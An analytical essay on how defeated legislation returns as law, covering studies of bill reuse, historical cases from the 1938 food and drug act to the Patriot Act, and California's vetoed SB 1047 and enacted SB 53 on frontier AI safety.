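In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) searched two decades of legislation for whole bills, rather than sections, that had become law as provisions of other bills. They call these bills hitchhikers, and found that they made up about half of all the bills that became law. So if 300 of 10,000 bills pass under their own number, roughly another 300 pass inside other bills, and the success rate rises from 3 to about 6 percent.

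The three political scientists write in LegBranch that members resort to this because Congress has time for few separate bills, and committee leaders and the majority party tend to reserve it for their own. The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so a senator with such a proposal has to get it into a House bill. More Senate bills become law inside House bills than on their own. Congress must pass some large bills every year, such as the defence authorisation bill, and these often carry many smaller proposals. Hitchhikers also attract less attention, so the three think members probably judge them more on their merits.

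Bills seem to become law as part of other measures more often than they used to. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* summarises a working paper by Craig Volden, Alan Wiseman and three colleagues, which covers 30 years and finds that more bills now become law this way than on their own. *Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece, 2024) gives the example of Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, who sponsored 41 bills in the Congress of 2007–08. None of them passed, but text she had written was included in other members' bills three times, and two of those became law.

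These findings are encouraging for anyone drafting a bill, but they only weakly support the comparison with Truman's health plan. A hitchhiker becomes law in the same Congress in which it was introduced, so it never really died. Casas and his co-authors had not yet studied bills that lapse and then become part of a law passed by a later Congress.

### Longer waits

Jeremy Gelman of the University of Nevada, Reno, traced each policy idea in seven modern landmark laws to the first bill that contained it, searching as far back as 1993. "Most ideas are pretty new," he said in Roll Call's *Where do ‘untraceable’ laws come from* (2025). Members realise that Congress is about to act on a subject and write proposals on it. The older ideas had usually first appeared in a bill only a few years before enactment, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of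 Policy Ideas in Congress*. About 15 percent of the laws' sections matched no earlier bill. Gelman thinks these were mostly late additions, which party leaders now often write or collect in private.

On this evidence, Medicare's thirteen years look unusual. But Gelman's method can underestimate an idea's age because it relies on matching text. If drafters rewrite a clause each time they reintroduce it, the match goes back only to the last rewrite.

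Text matching is generally poor at finding reused policy designs. Wilkerson and colleagues open their paper with the example of the Affordable Care Act's best-known provision, the requirement that individuals buy health insurance, which first appeared in Congress in Republican bills of 1993. Their comparison covers only bills from 2009 and 2010, so it can't find that link. A search going back to 1993 might also miss it if the later drafters used their own words. Truman's wage contributions would be equally hard to trace this way.

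Text matching can also exaggerate the influence of earlier bills. Two members may have copied the same model clause from an interest group. Or another member may have borrowed from the bill that became law, since most such bills circulate for months before they pass. Wilkerson and his co-authors acknowledge that their method can't establish causes.

*Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005) is one of two studies that started from bills. Burstein and his colleagues argued that research on Congress relied on biased samples, mostly of successes and controversial issues. They drew a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90 and followed them through later Congresses, treating near-identical bills as one proposal. Most proposals were on the agenda only briefly. The sample is small, but it is probably a better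 guide to what happens to an ordinary bill than any study of famous laws.

González-Aller (2018), in *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, used a much larger sample, 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015. She classed a bill as recycled if the same member had already introduced one with the same title. Recycled bills were less likely to get out of committee, pass the House and become law. In her model, which controls for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee positions, each repetition is associated with about a fifth lower odds of becoming law (coefficient −0.24).

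This doesn't show that reintroducing a bill harms its chances. Bills that pass easily don't need to be reintroduced, so those that are reintroduced are mostly ones that were always going to be hard to pass. Some do eventually pass. The law that requires health insurers to cover mental illness on the same terms as physical illness took twelve years and more than twenty bills. González-Aller's definition also excludes bills reintroduced by a different sponsor. The plan that became Medicare changed sponsors at least twice, and she would have counted it as a new bill each time.

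### AI bills

Mansur Ali Khan, Ahmed Rushdi and Mehmet Efe Akengin collected 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 for *From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They report that only 4.23 percent of these bills reached a "terminal outcome", compared with 6.25 percent of all bills.

The 4.23 percent is not a rate of enactment, because a terminal outcome means that Congress either passed the bill or declined it. It also doesn't match the counts on the poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, which lists 89 bills stalled in committee, 26 with no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 waiting on a calendar, 3 passed and 1 declined. Those add up to 146, not 150. The poster's formula divides passed and declined bills by all proposed bills, which gives 4 out of 150, or 2.7 percent. Three bills, or 2 percent, passed,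 and none of them was about AI safety.

Three laws from 150 bills, or 2 percent, is not clearly below the usual rate of about 3 percent. The usual rate would produce four or five laws, and the difference could easily be chance. The bills introduced in 2025 also had more than a year left to pass when the study ended. It is unclear whether the study checked for AI bills that passed inside larger ones, as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 did in a defence authorisation.

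The study also uses a logistic regression to estimate how each of twelve characteristics changes the odds that a bill stalls: eight subject categories, the chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the bill was bipartisan, and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors appeared to matter (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027). Khan and colleagues conclude that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall, perhaps because a broader coalition leads to more debate.

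That conclusion is too weak to justify turning away co-sponsors. When researchers test twelve characteristics at once, one will quite often look significant by luck. The AI study reports using the Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With twelve tests the threshold is about 0.004, and the p-value of 0.027 is above that. González-Aller studied some 700 times as many bills and found that those with more co-sponsors were slightly more likely to become law.

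### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Most major laws probably had failed predecessors, which people can cite in defence of drafting doomed bills. Sceptics can correctly answer that most failed bills lead nowhere. Some invented numbers show how both claims can be true.

Suppose that over twenty years 1,000 AI safety bills fail and 20 major AI laws pass. Sixteen of the laws each draw on three failed bills, and no failed bill contributes to more than one law. A historian who studies the 20 laws will find failed predecessors for 80 percent of them. A sceptic who studies the 1,000 failed bills will find that only 48, or 4.8 percent, contributed to a law. The second percentage is so much lower because there are fifty times as many failed bills as laws.

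Wilkerson and colleagues found that 136 of the 383 laws enacted by the Congress of 2009–10, about 36 percent, shared policy ideas with bills that members had introduced earlier. But those 779 earlier bills were only about 7 percent of all the bills introduced. These figures cover only borrowing within the two years. Both percentages are rough, since the matching left out some subjects, such as public lands and tariffs, while the totals include them.

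Someone deciding whether to draft a bill needs the sceptic's rate. The historian's rate applies only once a law exists, and the drafter doesn't know whether there will be one. Still, the average over all failed bills may be misleading for a particular bill. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented bills had a committee hearing, and that these supplied most of the useful material:

| Invented figures | Contributed to a later law | Led nowhere | Total | Rate |
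|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed bills with a hearing | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Failed bills without a hearing | 18 | 882 | 900 | 2% |
| All failed bills | 48 | 952 | 1,000 | 4.8% |

A drafter who can get a hearing for a bill has a much better than average chance of seeing its content become law, though perhaps only because committees choose the more promising bills. A one-in-twenty chance could still justify the work, since drafting a bill takes a few months of staff time and a law may last for decades.

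Nobody seems to have collected real data for this table, which would mean following failed bills across Congresses and sorting them by how far they got. The closest evidence is on which bills become law in the first place. In González-Aller's model, a bill's odds of becoming law nearly double when its sponsor sits on the committee that receives it, and nearly double again when the sponsor chairs a committee.

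## Other defeated bills: which returned, and in what form

Medicare's hospital plan passed after thirteen years, within months of an election. Six other American cases give some idea of whether that is typical, though they are not a random sample. Four are famous because a major law followed, so they can show how defeated proposals return, but not how often. This section includes the other two because Congress has passed nothing like the original proposals.

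| Defeated proposal | Wait | What reopened the matter | What survived | Who redrafted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug bill, 1933 | 5 years, to the 1938 Act | It never quite closed; about 100 deaths from a medicine in 1937 added urgency | Most rules on food, labels and cosmetics, but not control of advertising | Food and drug officials, the sponsor and his adviser, House lawyers, industry lawyers |
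| Kefauver's drug bill, 1961 | 18 months, to the 1962 amendments | News of birth defects from thalidomide | Proof that a drug works, but not the patent provisions | Health department officials, an industry lawyer, the White House |
| Republican health bills, 1993 | 16 years, to the Affordable Care Act | A Massachusetts law of 2006, then the 2008 election | The duty to have health insurance | Massachusetts, then Democrats in Congress |
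| Wiretap proposals, 1995–96 | 5 years, to the Patriot Act | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Wider wiretapping powers | The Justice Department and congressional leaders |
| Waxman-Markey emissions bill, 2009 | 13 years, to the subsidies of 2022 | Narrow Democratic control of Congress | The aim, but not the mechanism | Senate Democrats |
| Privacy bills, 2022 and 2024 | No law yet | Nothing so far | Much of the 2022 design, in the 2024 bill | Committee leaders |

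### The food and drug bill, 1933–38

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials prosecute the makers of adulterated or mislabelled products and seize the goods. It did not cover cosmetics or ban dangerous medicines that were accurately labelled. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the Act. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lawyers from Tugwell's department and three outside advisers wrote a new bill in under three months. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it on 12 June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

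David Cavers, a law professor and one of the advisers, published *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history of the bill, soon after it passed. He admits that he is a biased judge, but he also criticizes his own side. The drafters had asked manufacturers for their opinions without showing them any text, and Cavers came to think this was a mistake because it caused a suspicion that never went away.

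Copeland introduced a revised bill in January 1934, another a few weeks later, and new ones in 1935 and 1937. One bill went through ten committee prints. The Senate passed the 1935 bill, but only after voting 44–29 to limit the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. The House passed its own version in 1936. By then the Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising in general, was lobbying to keep the FDA from regulating it. Copeland offered to give the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health, but the House rejected this 190–70, and the bill died when that Congress ended. The Senate passed the 1937 bill in March, but the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

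In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, as a liquid dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers counted at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* puts the number at 105. The FDA recovered most of the stock, but its only legal ground was that the company had called the product an elixir, which means a solution in alcohol, when it contained no alcohol.

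The FDA's history, *Part II*, credits the public outcry with reshaping the rules on drugs and pushing the bill through Congress. Cavers supports the first claim but not really the second. He thought there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some law would pass, because the manufacturers depended on their customers' goodwill and feared that killing the bill would damage that goodwill and only bring on another campaign. The Senate had also passed its bill months before the first deaths. Still, the House had let the bill sit through 1937 and passed it in June 1938, so the deaths probably sped up its passage.

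The deaths' effect on the bill's content is much clearer. In 1933 the drafters had kept to the existing system, in which officials acted after an offence. Cavers considered a licensing system politically impossible and doubted that the science was ready for one. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill that barred companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate, and a House committee put a fuller version into the main bill. Under the final text, a company had to submit its safety tests and could start selling after 60 days if officials had not objected. The best-known part of the 1938 Act was therefore in none of the earlier drafts. Cavers thought the poisonings could well have happened even if Congress had passed one of those drafts.

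The rest of the Act did come from the failed bills. It covered cosmetics, let officials set legally binding definitions of foods, and required drug labels to carry directions and warnings. Other provisions were lost along the way:

- Quality grades for food went in 1934, after magazine publishers objected that grades would make brand advertising less valuable.
- A duty to state on the label that a drug relieved a disease but did not cure it had gone by 1935.
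- Control of advertising went to the Federal Trade Commission, under a separate law with weaker penalties.

Some of Cavers's allies thought the first revision had already "emasculated" the bill. Others might say that the original provoked the opposition by being so drastic, and that a milder bill would have ended up stronger. Cavers granted that this was arguable, but he was certain Congress would have cut down any bill, even one identical to the law it finally passed. He also noticed that the industries gradually learned to tolerate provisions they had at first abhorred, which is very close to what Kingdon later called "softening up."

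### Kefauver's bill and thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much. In April 1961 he introduced S. 1552, which would have changed patent rules to lower prices, required manufacturers to hold licences, and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

Wilbur Cohen, the strategist behind Medicare, also managed this bill for the Kennedy administration, and he described the episode in a National Library of Medicine interview, *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974). The bill was not a priority at first, since he was busy with education and Medicare. In April 1962, after a subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions, Kennedy backed what was left and told the committee's chairman that it contained his main recommendations (*Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, 1962). The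 bill still lacked the votes to pass. Kennedy suggested a deal with Kefauver on patents, but Cohen refused to pursue one unless ordered, because it would not add a single vote.

Cohen instead negotiated with Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug companies, and staff of the conservative senators. They agreed on amendments, but nobody told Kefauver. When the amendments appeared in June, he denounced the "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. The health secretary then told a House committee that the administration didn't support the amendments, and the bill appeared to have failed.

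Doctors abroad had given the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of children had been born with missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. Reporters learned that the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to some 1,200 American doctors for trials. In her column of early August (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1962), Eleanor Roosevelt described a newspaper cartoon that showed two of Kefauver's opponents reading the news with his bill in the waste basket behind them.

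Within days, the president sent the committee stronger amendments, which he called essential in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy, 1962). Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and he signed it on 10 October. The bill never strictly failed, because it became law in the same Congress under its original number, but it is included here because most people had given up on it.

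A week after the signing, Time's *Medicine* (1962) concluded that the shock over thalidomide had got the law passed, not Kefauver's three years of investigation. That is probably right about the votes, but it doesn't explain why the law required proof that drugs worked. The objection to thalidomide was that it was unsafe, not that it was ineffective, and Kelsey had kept it off the market using the safety test in the 1938 Act. A law written only in response to thalidomide would have tightened the rules on trials, as this one did by requiring evidence from animal tests before companies tried a drug on people. It would have had little reason to require proof of effectiveness. That requirement came from the earlier bill, and Cohen recalled that the administration had supported it from the start.

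Cohen made a similar argument. He said thalidomide guaranteed that Congress would pass something, but it could have been a bill aimed only at thalidomide, and the months of bargaining had settled what else went in. He was defending his own negotiations eleven years later, and he couldn't remember which amendments he had supported. The rule on effectiveness is better evidence than his memory, and it is the clearest sign in any of these cases that a ready draft can change what legislators pass after a disaster.

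The law did much less for Kefauver's original purpose, which was to increase price competition among drug makers. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Congress had removed most of the provisions meant to do this. *Time* magazine expected the law to raise some drug prices by a few cents.

The 1938 Act also influenced the 1962 law in a way you couldn't find by comparing their texts. Cohen read the history of the 1938 Act and asked what Congress could have enacted then that would have made a lasting difference. His answer was a federal manufacturing standard with inspections, which replaced Kefauver's licensing of manufacturers. The companies didn't oppose it because it also bound their competitors. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) records that the law also transferred control of prescription drug advertising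 to the FDA. So part of what the 1933 bill had lost became law 29 years later.

### The health bills of 1993

The individual mandate, the Affordable Care Act's requirement to have health insurance, is easier to trace through its political history than through its text. Fox News' *Individual health care insurance mandate has roots two decades long* starts with a 1989 proposal by Stuart Butler of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The idea appealed to conservatives because people without insurance still get treated after an accident, and somebody else pays. KFF Health News quotes Mark Pauly, an economist who had helped develop the idea, saying that people shouldn't be allowed to "free-ride on the charity of fellow citizens".

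In 1993 President Clinton proposed universal health coverage, mostly through employers. Republican senators responded with their own bills. The important one was John Chafee's, introduced on 23 November with twenty co-sponsors. KFF Health News calls all the co-sponsors Republicans, but *Republican Origins of Democratic Health Care Provision* counts two Democrats among them. Neither Clinton's bill nor Chafee's passed.

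The mandate first became law in Massachusetts. A 2006 law, signed by the Republican governor Mitt Romney, required adults to have insurance if they could afford it and, from 2007, to confirm on their tax returns that they had it. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, lists the law as a template for the Affordable Care Act, which President Obama signed in March 2010. Mertens (2010), in *Chart*, compared the Senate's version of the act with Chafee's bill during the debate and found some similarities.

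By then the two parties had switched positions on the individual mandate. Obama had campaigned in 2008 without a mandate for adults, and Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, who had both supported the idea in 1993, opposed it. The provision returned without its original sponsors' support, in a law very different from the Chafee bill those Republicans had signed. Anyone who drafts a bill in the hope that it will return should probably expect to lose control of it.

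Congress may not have needed Chafee's 1993 bill. Butler had published the idea four years earlier, and Massachusetts might still have passed its law without the bill. By 2009 Congress could study that state's working programme, including its enrolment figures and the complaints about it. The bill did give Democrats a record of Republican support, which they quoted often in 2009, but this won them no Republican votes.

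### Surveillance powers, 1995–2001

After the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress for wider wiretapping powers in terrorism cases, including easier use of roving wiretaps, which follow a person from one telephone to the next. Conservatives who distrusted the federal police joined civil libertarians in opposing the request, and Congress left most of it out of the antiterrorism law of 1996. In 1998 Congress granted a narrower set of powers.

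The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed the politics in a week. On 19 September, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft that combined old requests with new ones. The House Judiciary Committee approved a more cautious version by 36 votes to 0. On 12 October, House leaders replaced this text with one much closer to the Senate's, and the House voted on it the same day. President Bush signed the final Patriot Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

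Sections 206 and 215 matter most here. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps in foreign intelligence investigations (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Section 215 let investigators ask the special intelligence court for "any tangible thing", and lowered the standard they had to meet. The 1998 law had covered only the records of a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

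From 2006 the National Security Agency used section 215 to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public learned of this only in 2013, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigned against the programme, argued that section 215 did not allow it, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 2015. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month.

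When a disaster revives a proposal that legislators have already rejected, the original objections can go unresolved. The attacks made more legislators willing to vote for wider surveillance, but the objections of 1996 had not been answered. With a few more weeks in committee, legislators might have defined which records the government could demand, and how many. They were able to act so quickly because they had the old drafts to work from. The drug bill that Congress passed in a hurry in 1962, by contrast, had already been through years of hearings and a line-by-line review by the industry's lawyers.

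Congress built one good safeguard into the Patriot Act by setting sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005, which forced it to review them. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* reports that both chambers voted to make fourteen of them permanent and to keep expiry dates on sections 206 and 215. Legislators apparently thought most of the revived powers were sound, though by 2005 it would also have been awkward to take them away. Sections 206 and 215 lapsed in March 2020.

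### Emissions and privacy

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions from most of the economy. Companies would have needed a permit for each ton and could have traded permits with one another. The House passed it 219–212 in June 2009. The Senate never voted on it, and Senate Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010.

Congress next passed a major climate law in 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act offered about $370 billion, largely in tax credits, to companies and households that invested in clean energy, and it had no cap or permits. Democrats had only 50 senators, so they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but is limited to taxes and spending. Subsidies fit those limits much more easily than a new regulatory system would have. Democrats also needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a senator from a coal state who had fired a rifle at a copy of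 the emissions-trading bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement. He negotiated the final text.

The 2022 law is hardly a descendant of the 2009 Waxman-Markey bill, since they share little more than a purpose. Tax credits for wind power date from 1992, long before the bill. At most, the bill's defeat influenced the later agenda by persuading many Democrats that voters would accept subsidies more readily than a price on carbon. The subsidies were not especially durable, since a Republican Congress cut back many of them in 2025 through the same procedure that had passed them.

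The privacy bills have not produced a law. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. It would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and required large companies to assess the effects of their algorithms. It would also have preempted, or overridden, most state privacy laws. Californians objected that their state's law was stronger. The House Speaker represented a California district, and the bill never reached the floor.

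In April 2024 the chairs of the responsible House and Senate committees released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act for comment before its formal introduction. It kept much of the earlier design, including the limits on data and the preemption of state law. In June its sponsors removed the civil rights provisions and the duties on algorithms to win over House Republican leaders. The bill lost the support of civil rights groups, the leaders still did not back it, and the House committee cancelled its vote at the last minute. The first bill lapsed in January 2023 and the second in January 2025. Congress has not enacted a successor to either, while about twenty states have their own comprehensive privacy laws.

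A nearly unanimous committee vote was therefore not enough to get the bill enacted, and a second attempt two years later also failed, even with the Senate chair's support. The disputes over preemption and people's right to sue were the same both times. Data breaches also happen so often that no single one seems to have shocked Congress into acting.

### Which case is closest to AI safety

The food and drug bill of 1933 is probably the nearest match, and a better one than Medicare. Medicare paid hospital bills for millions of old people who knew they stood to benefit and who voted. A safety law imposes costs on the makers of a product to prevent harm to people who mostly can't be identified beforehand. Cavers complained that the public barely knew his bill existed, and in five years *The New York Times* put it on the front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate gallery. Frontier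 AI gets far more coverage, but the beneficiaries of an AI safety bill are just as hard to organise.

The drafting problems are similar too. In 1933 officials had to regulate a technical product whose makers knew more about it than they did, and decide whether to punish harm afterwards or check products before sale. The drafters of AI bills face a similar choice between requiring disclosure and reporting or requiring a licence. The drug case suggests that a disaster can quickly move Congress to require approval before sale. An approval requirement that seemed hopeless in 1933 went through the Senate without debate in 1938.

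This precedent should worry opponents of AI licensing, but it only partly supports drafting licensing bills in advance. Congress wrote a workable requirement within a few months of the deaths that prompted the 1938 law. The failed bills supplied the rest of that law, and the FDA, which ran it, already had scientists, inspectors and decades of court cases to learn from. No federal agency has comparable experience with frontier models, so the details of an AI licence would be much harder to improvise.

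The drug makers of the 1930s were also scattered across nearly every congressional district, whereas a handful of companies build frontier models. The elixir deaths were easy to trace, because people died after drinking it and investigators could find the remaining bottles. An AI failure might be much harder to trace to one model or one decision by its developer, and a company could dispute the cause for years. Thalidomide showed that harm abroad can be enough to revive a bill if the same product has nearly reached the American market.

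This argument assumes that disasters lead to regulation, an account that political scientists treat with some suspicion. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which is about the 1938 Act, says scholars commonly claim that new regulation follows a crisis or scandal. In that account, public outrage forces politicians to act, while in the rival capture theory, industries shape regulation to suit themselves. Both partly fit the two drug laws, since deaths led Congress to pass them but company lawyers still helped write the text. No one keeps a list of the disasters after which Congress did nothing, and it would probably be long.

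## State laws: from SB 1047 to SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act

California has the only completed case of a frontier AI safety bill that failed and later became law in a milder form. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. The wait was much shorter than for the food and drug bill of 1933 or Medicare's hospital plan. New York's RAISE Act also uses some of SB 1047's wording, including part of a reporting rule that California dropped.

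### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

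The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

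A developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely, before starting to train it
- write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, and publish a redacted copy
- assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before using or releasing it, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests
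- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and publish a redacted report
- send the state Attorney General a yearly compliance statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior
- report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours

The most demanding rules would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from using or releasing a model that posed one. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models.

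The Attorney General could have sued for damages or for an order to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

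The bill also protected whistleblowers. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off their access. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final text by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks,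 while a small model making critical decisions would face none.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on much else. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He also wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI. That is fairly good evidence of an agenda effect, because Newsom had just vetoed the bill.

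Newsom may not have given all his reasons in his veto message, since technology companies had lobbied hard for a veto. An override in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Senate had the votes, but the Assembly was six short. The last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending", and the legislature never took up the veto. Wiener already had majorities in both chambers, so the next bill mainly had to satisfy Newsom.

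### The report between the two bills

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to help the state regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

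The report mostly recommended ways for the state and the public to learn more about what developers were doing. It said that developers should disclose their safety practices, outside evaluators should examine their models, the law should protect whistleblowers, and the state should collect reports of harmful incidents. The group considered computing power a useful threshold, but thought legislators should usually combine it with other measures. It did not endorse any bill, though it warned that the opportunity to make policy would not last, which was an argument for legislating soon.

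Wiener had already introduced SB 53, on 7 January 2025, and the version the Senate passed in May consisted largely of two pieces of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. After the report came out, the Assembly added duties to publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report incidents. The Senate's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), dates the final amendments to 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted.

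SB 53 begins with a list of findings, several of which follow the report by the governor's experts almost sentence by sentence. The report named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the matching finding in SB 53 leaves out the evaluations. The experts had recommended outside checks, so their advice does not explain why SB 1047's audit duty disappeared.

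### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September with 59 votes in favour, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate's vote was almost the same as for SB 1047, which again suggests that Wiener made most of his concessions to get the governor's signature.

The table compares the two bills. The text of SB 53 is from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws.

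| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train | More than 10^26 operations, at any cost | Kept, and slightly widened |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains such a model | Full duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | Narrowed |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Kept, with new thresholds |
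| Safety framework | Must be good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care | Must describe the developer's approach to ten topics; the developer must follow it | Weakened |
| Reasonable care | A legal duty | Mentioned only as a hope in the findings | Dropped |
| Unreasonably risky models | No use or release | No rule | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it before training starts | No rule | Dropped |
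| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; the developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Statements to the public and the state | Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | No signed statement; a ban on materially false or misleading claims | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weakened |
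| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on safety | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Kept for fewer people |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent, if there is harm or imminent danger; damages | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Much lower, but easier to impose |
| Oversight | A new board; an agency updates the computing thresholds | No board; a department recommends changes to the legislature | Mostly dropped |
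| Computing clusters | Operators must identify large customers | No rule | Dropped |
| CalCompute | A consortium draws up a plan | The same, in nearly the same words | Kept |
| Transparency report | No separate report | Required with each new model | New |
| Models used inside the company | Covered by the general duties | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months | New |

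SB 53 reuses SB 1047's text most clearly in the section on CalCompute. Whole paragraphs are identical apart from small edits, a deadline one year later, and new rules on who appoints the consortium. But this may turn out to be the least important of the reused parts, because in both bills the section has no effect until the legislature funds it.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions also copy SB 1047, though less closely. Both bills let employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and entitle them to monthly updates on the investigation. SB 53 protects fewer people but gives them more help in court. For example, once an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

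The two bills also define artificial intelligence in the same words, but this is weak evidence of borrowing from SB 1047. Much of the wording comes from an OECD definition that many legislatures have used. Wilkerson and his colleagues had to filter this kind of boilerplate out of their matches.

The safety framework is the most important design the two laws share, and the hardest to credit to SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice. Companies had been free to stop, and the legislature added a legal duty to publish a framework and follow it. SB 1047 would have judged the framework against an outside standard, whereas SB 53 mostly holds a company to what it has written. A company can therefore lower its risk of a penalty by promising less, as long as it covers the ten topics.

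Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The law he signed still selects models by computing power, and it adds a revenue test that limits the heavier duties to large companies. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model but little revenue would have had all of SB 1047's duties. Under SB 53 it must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and not mislead the public, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The legislature addressed the objection in the bill's findings, which note that smaller developers' models may need more legislation later. Newsom may have accepted the threshold because the duties attached to it were lighter, or he may never have cared about it as much as his veto message implied.

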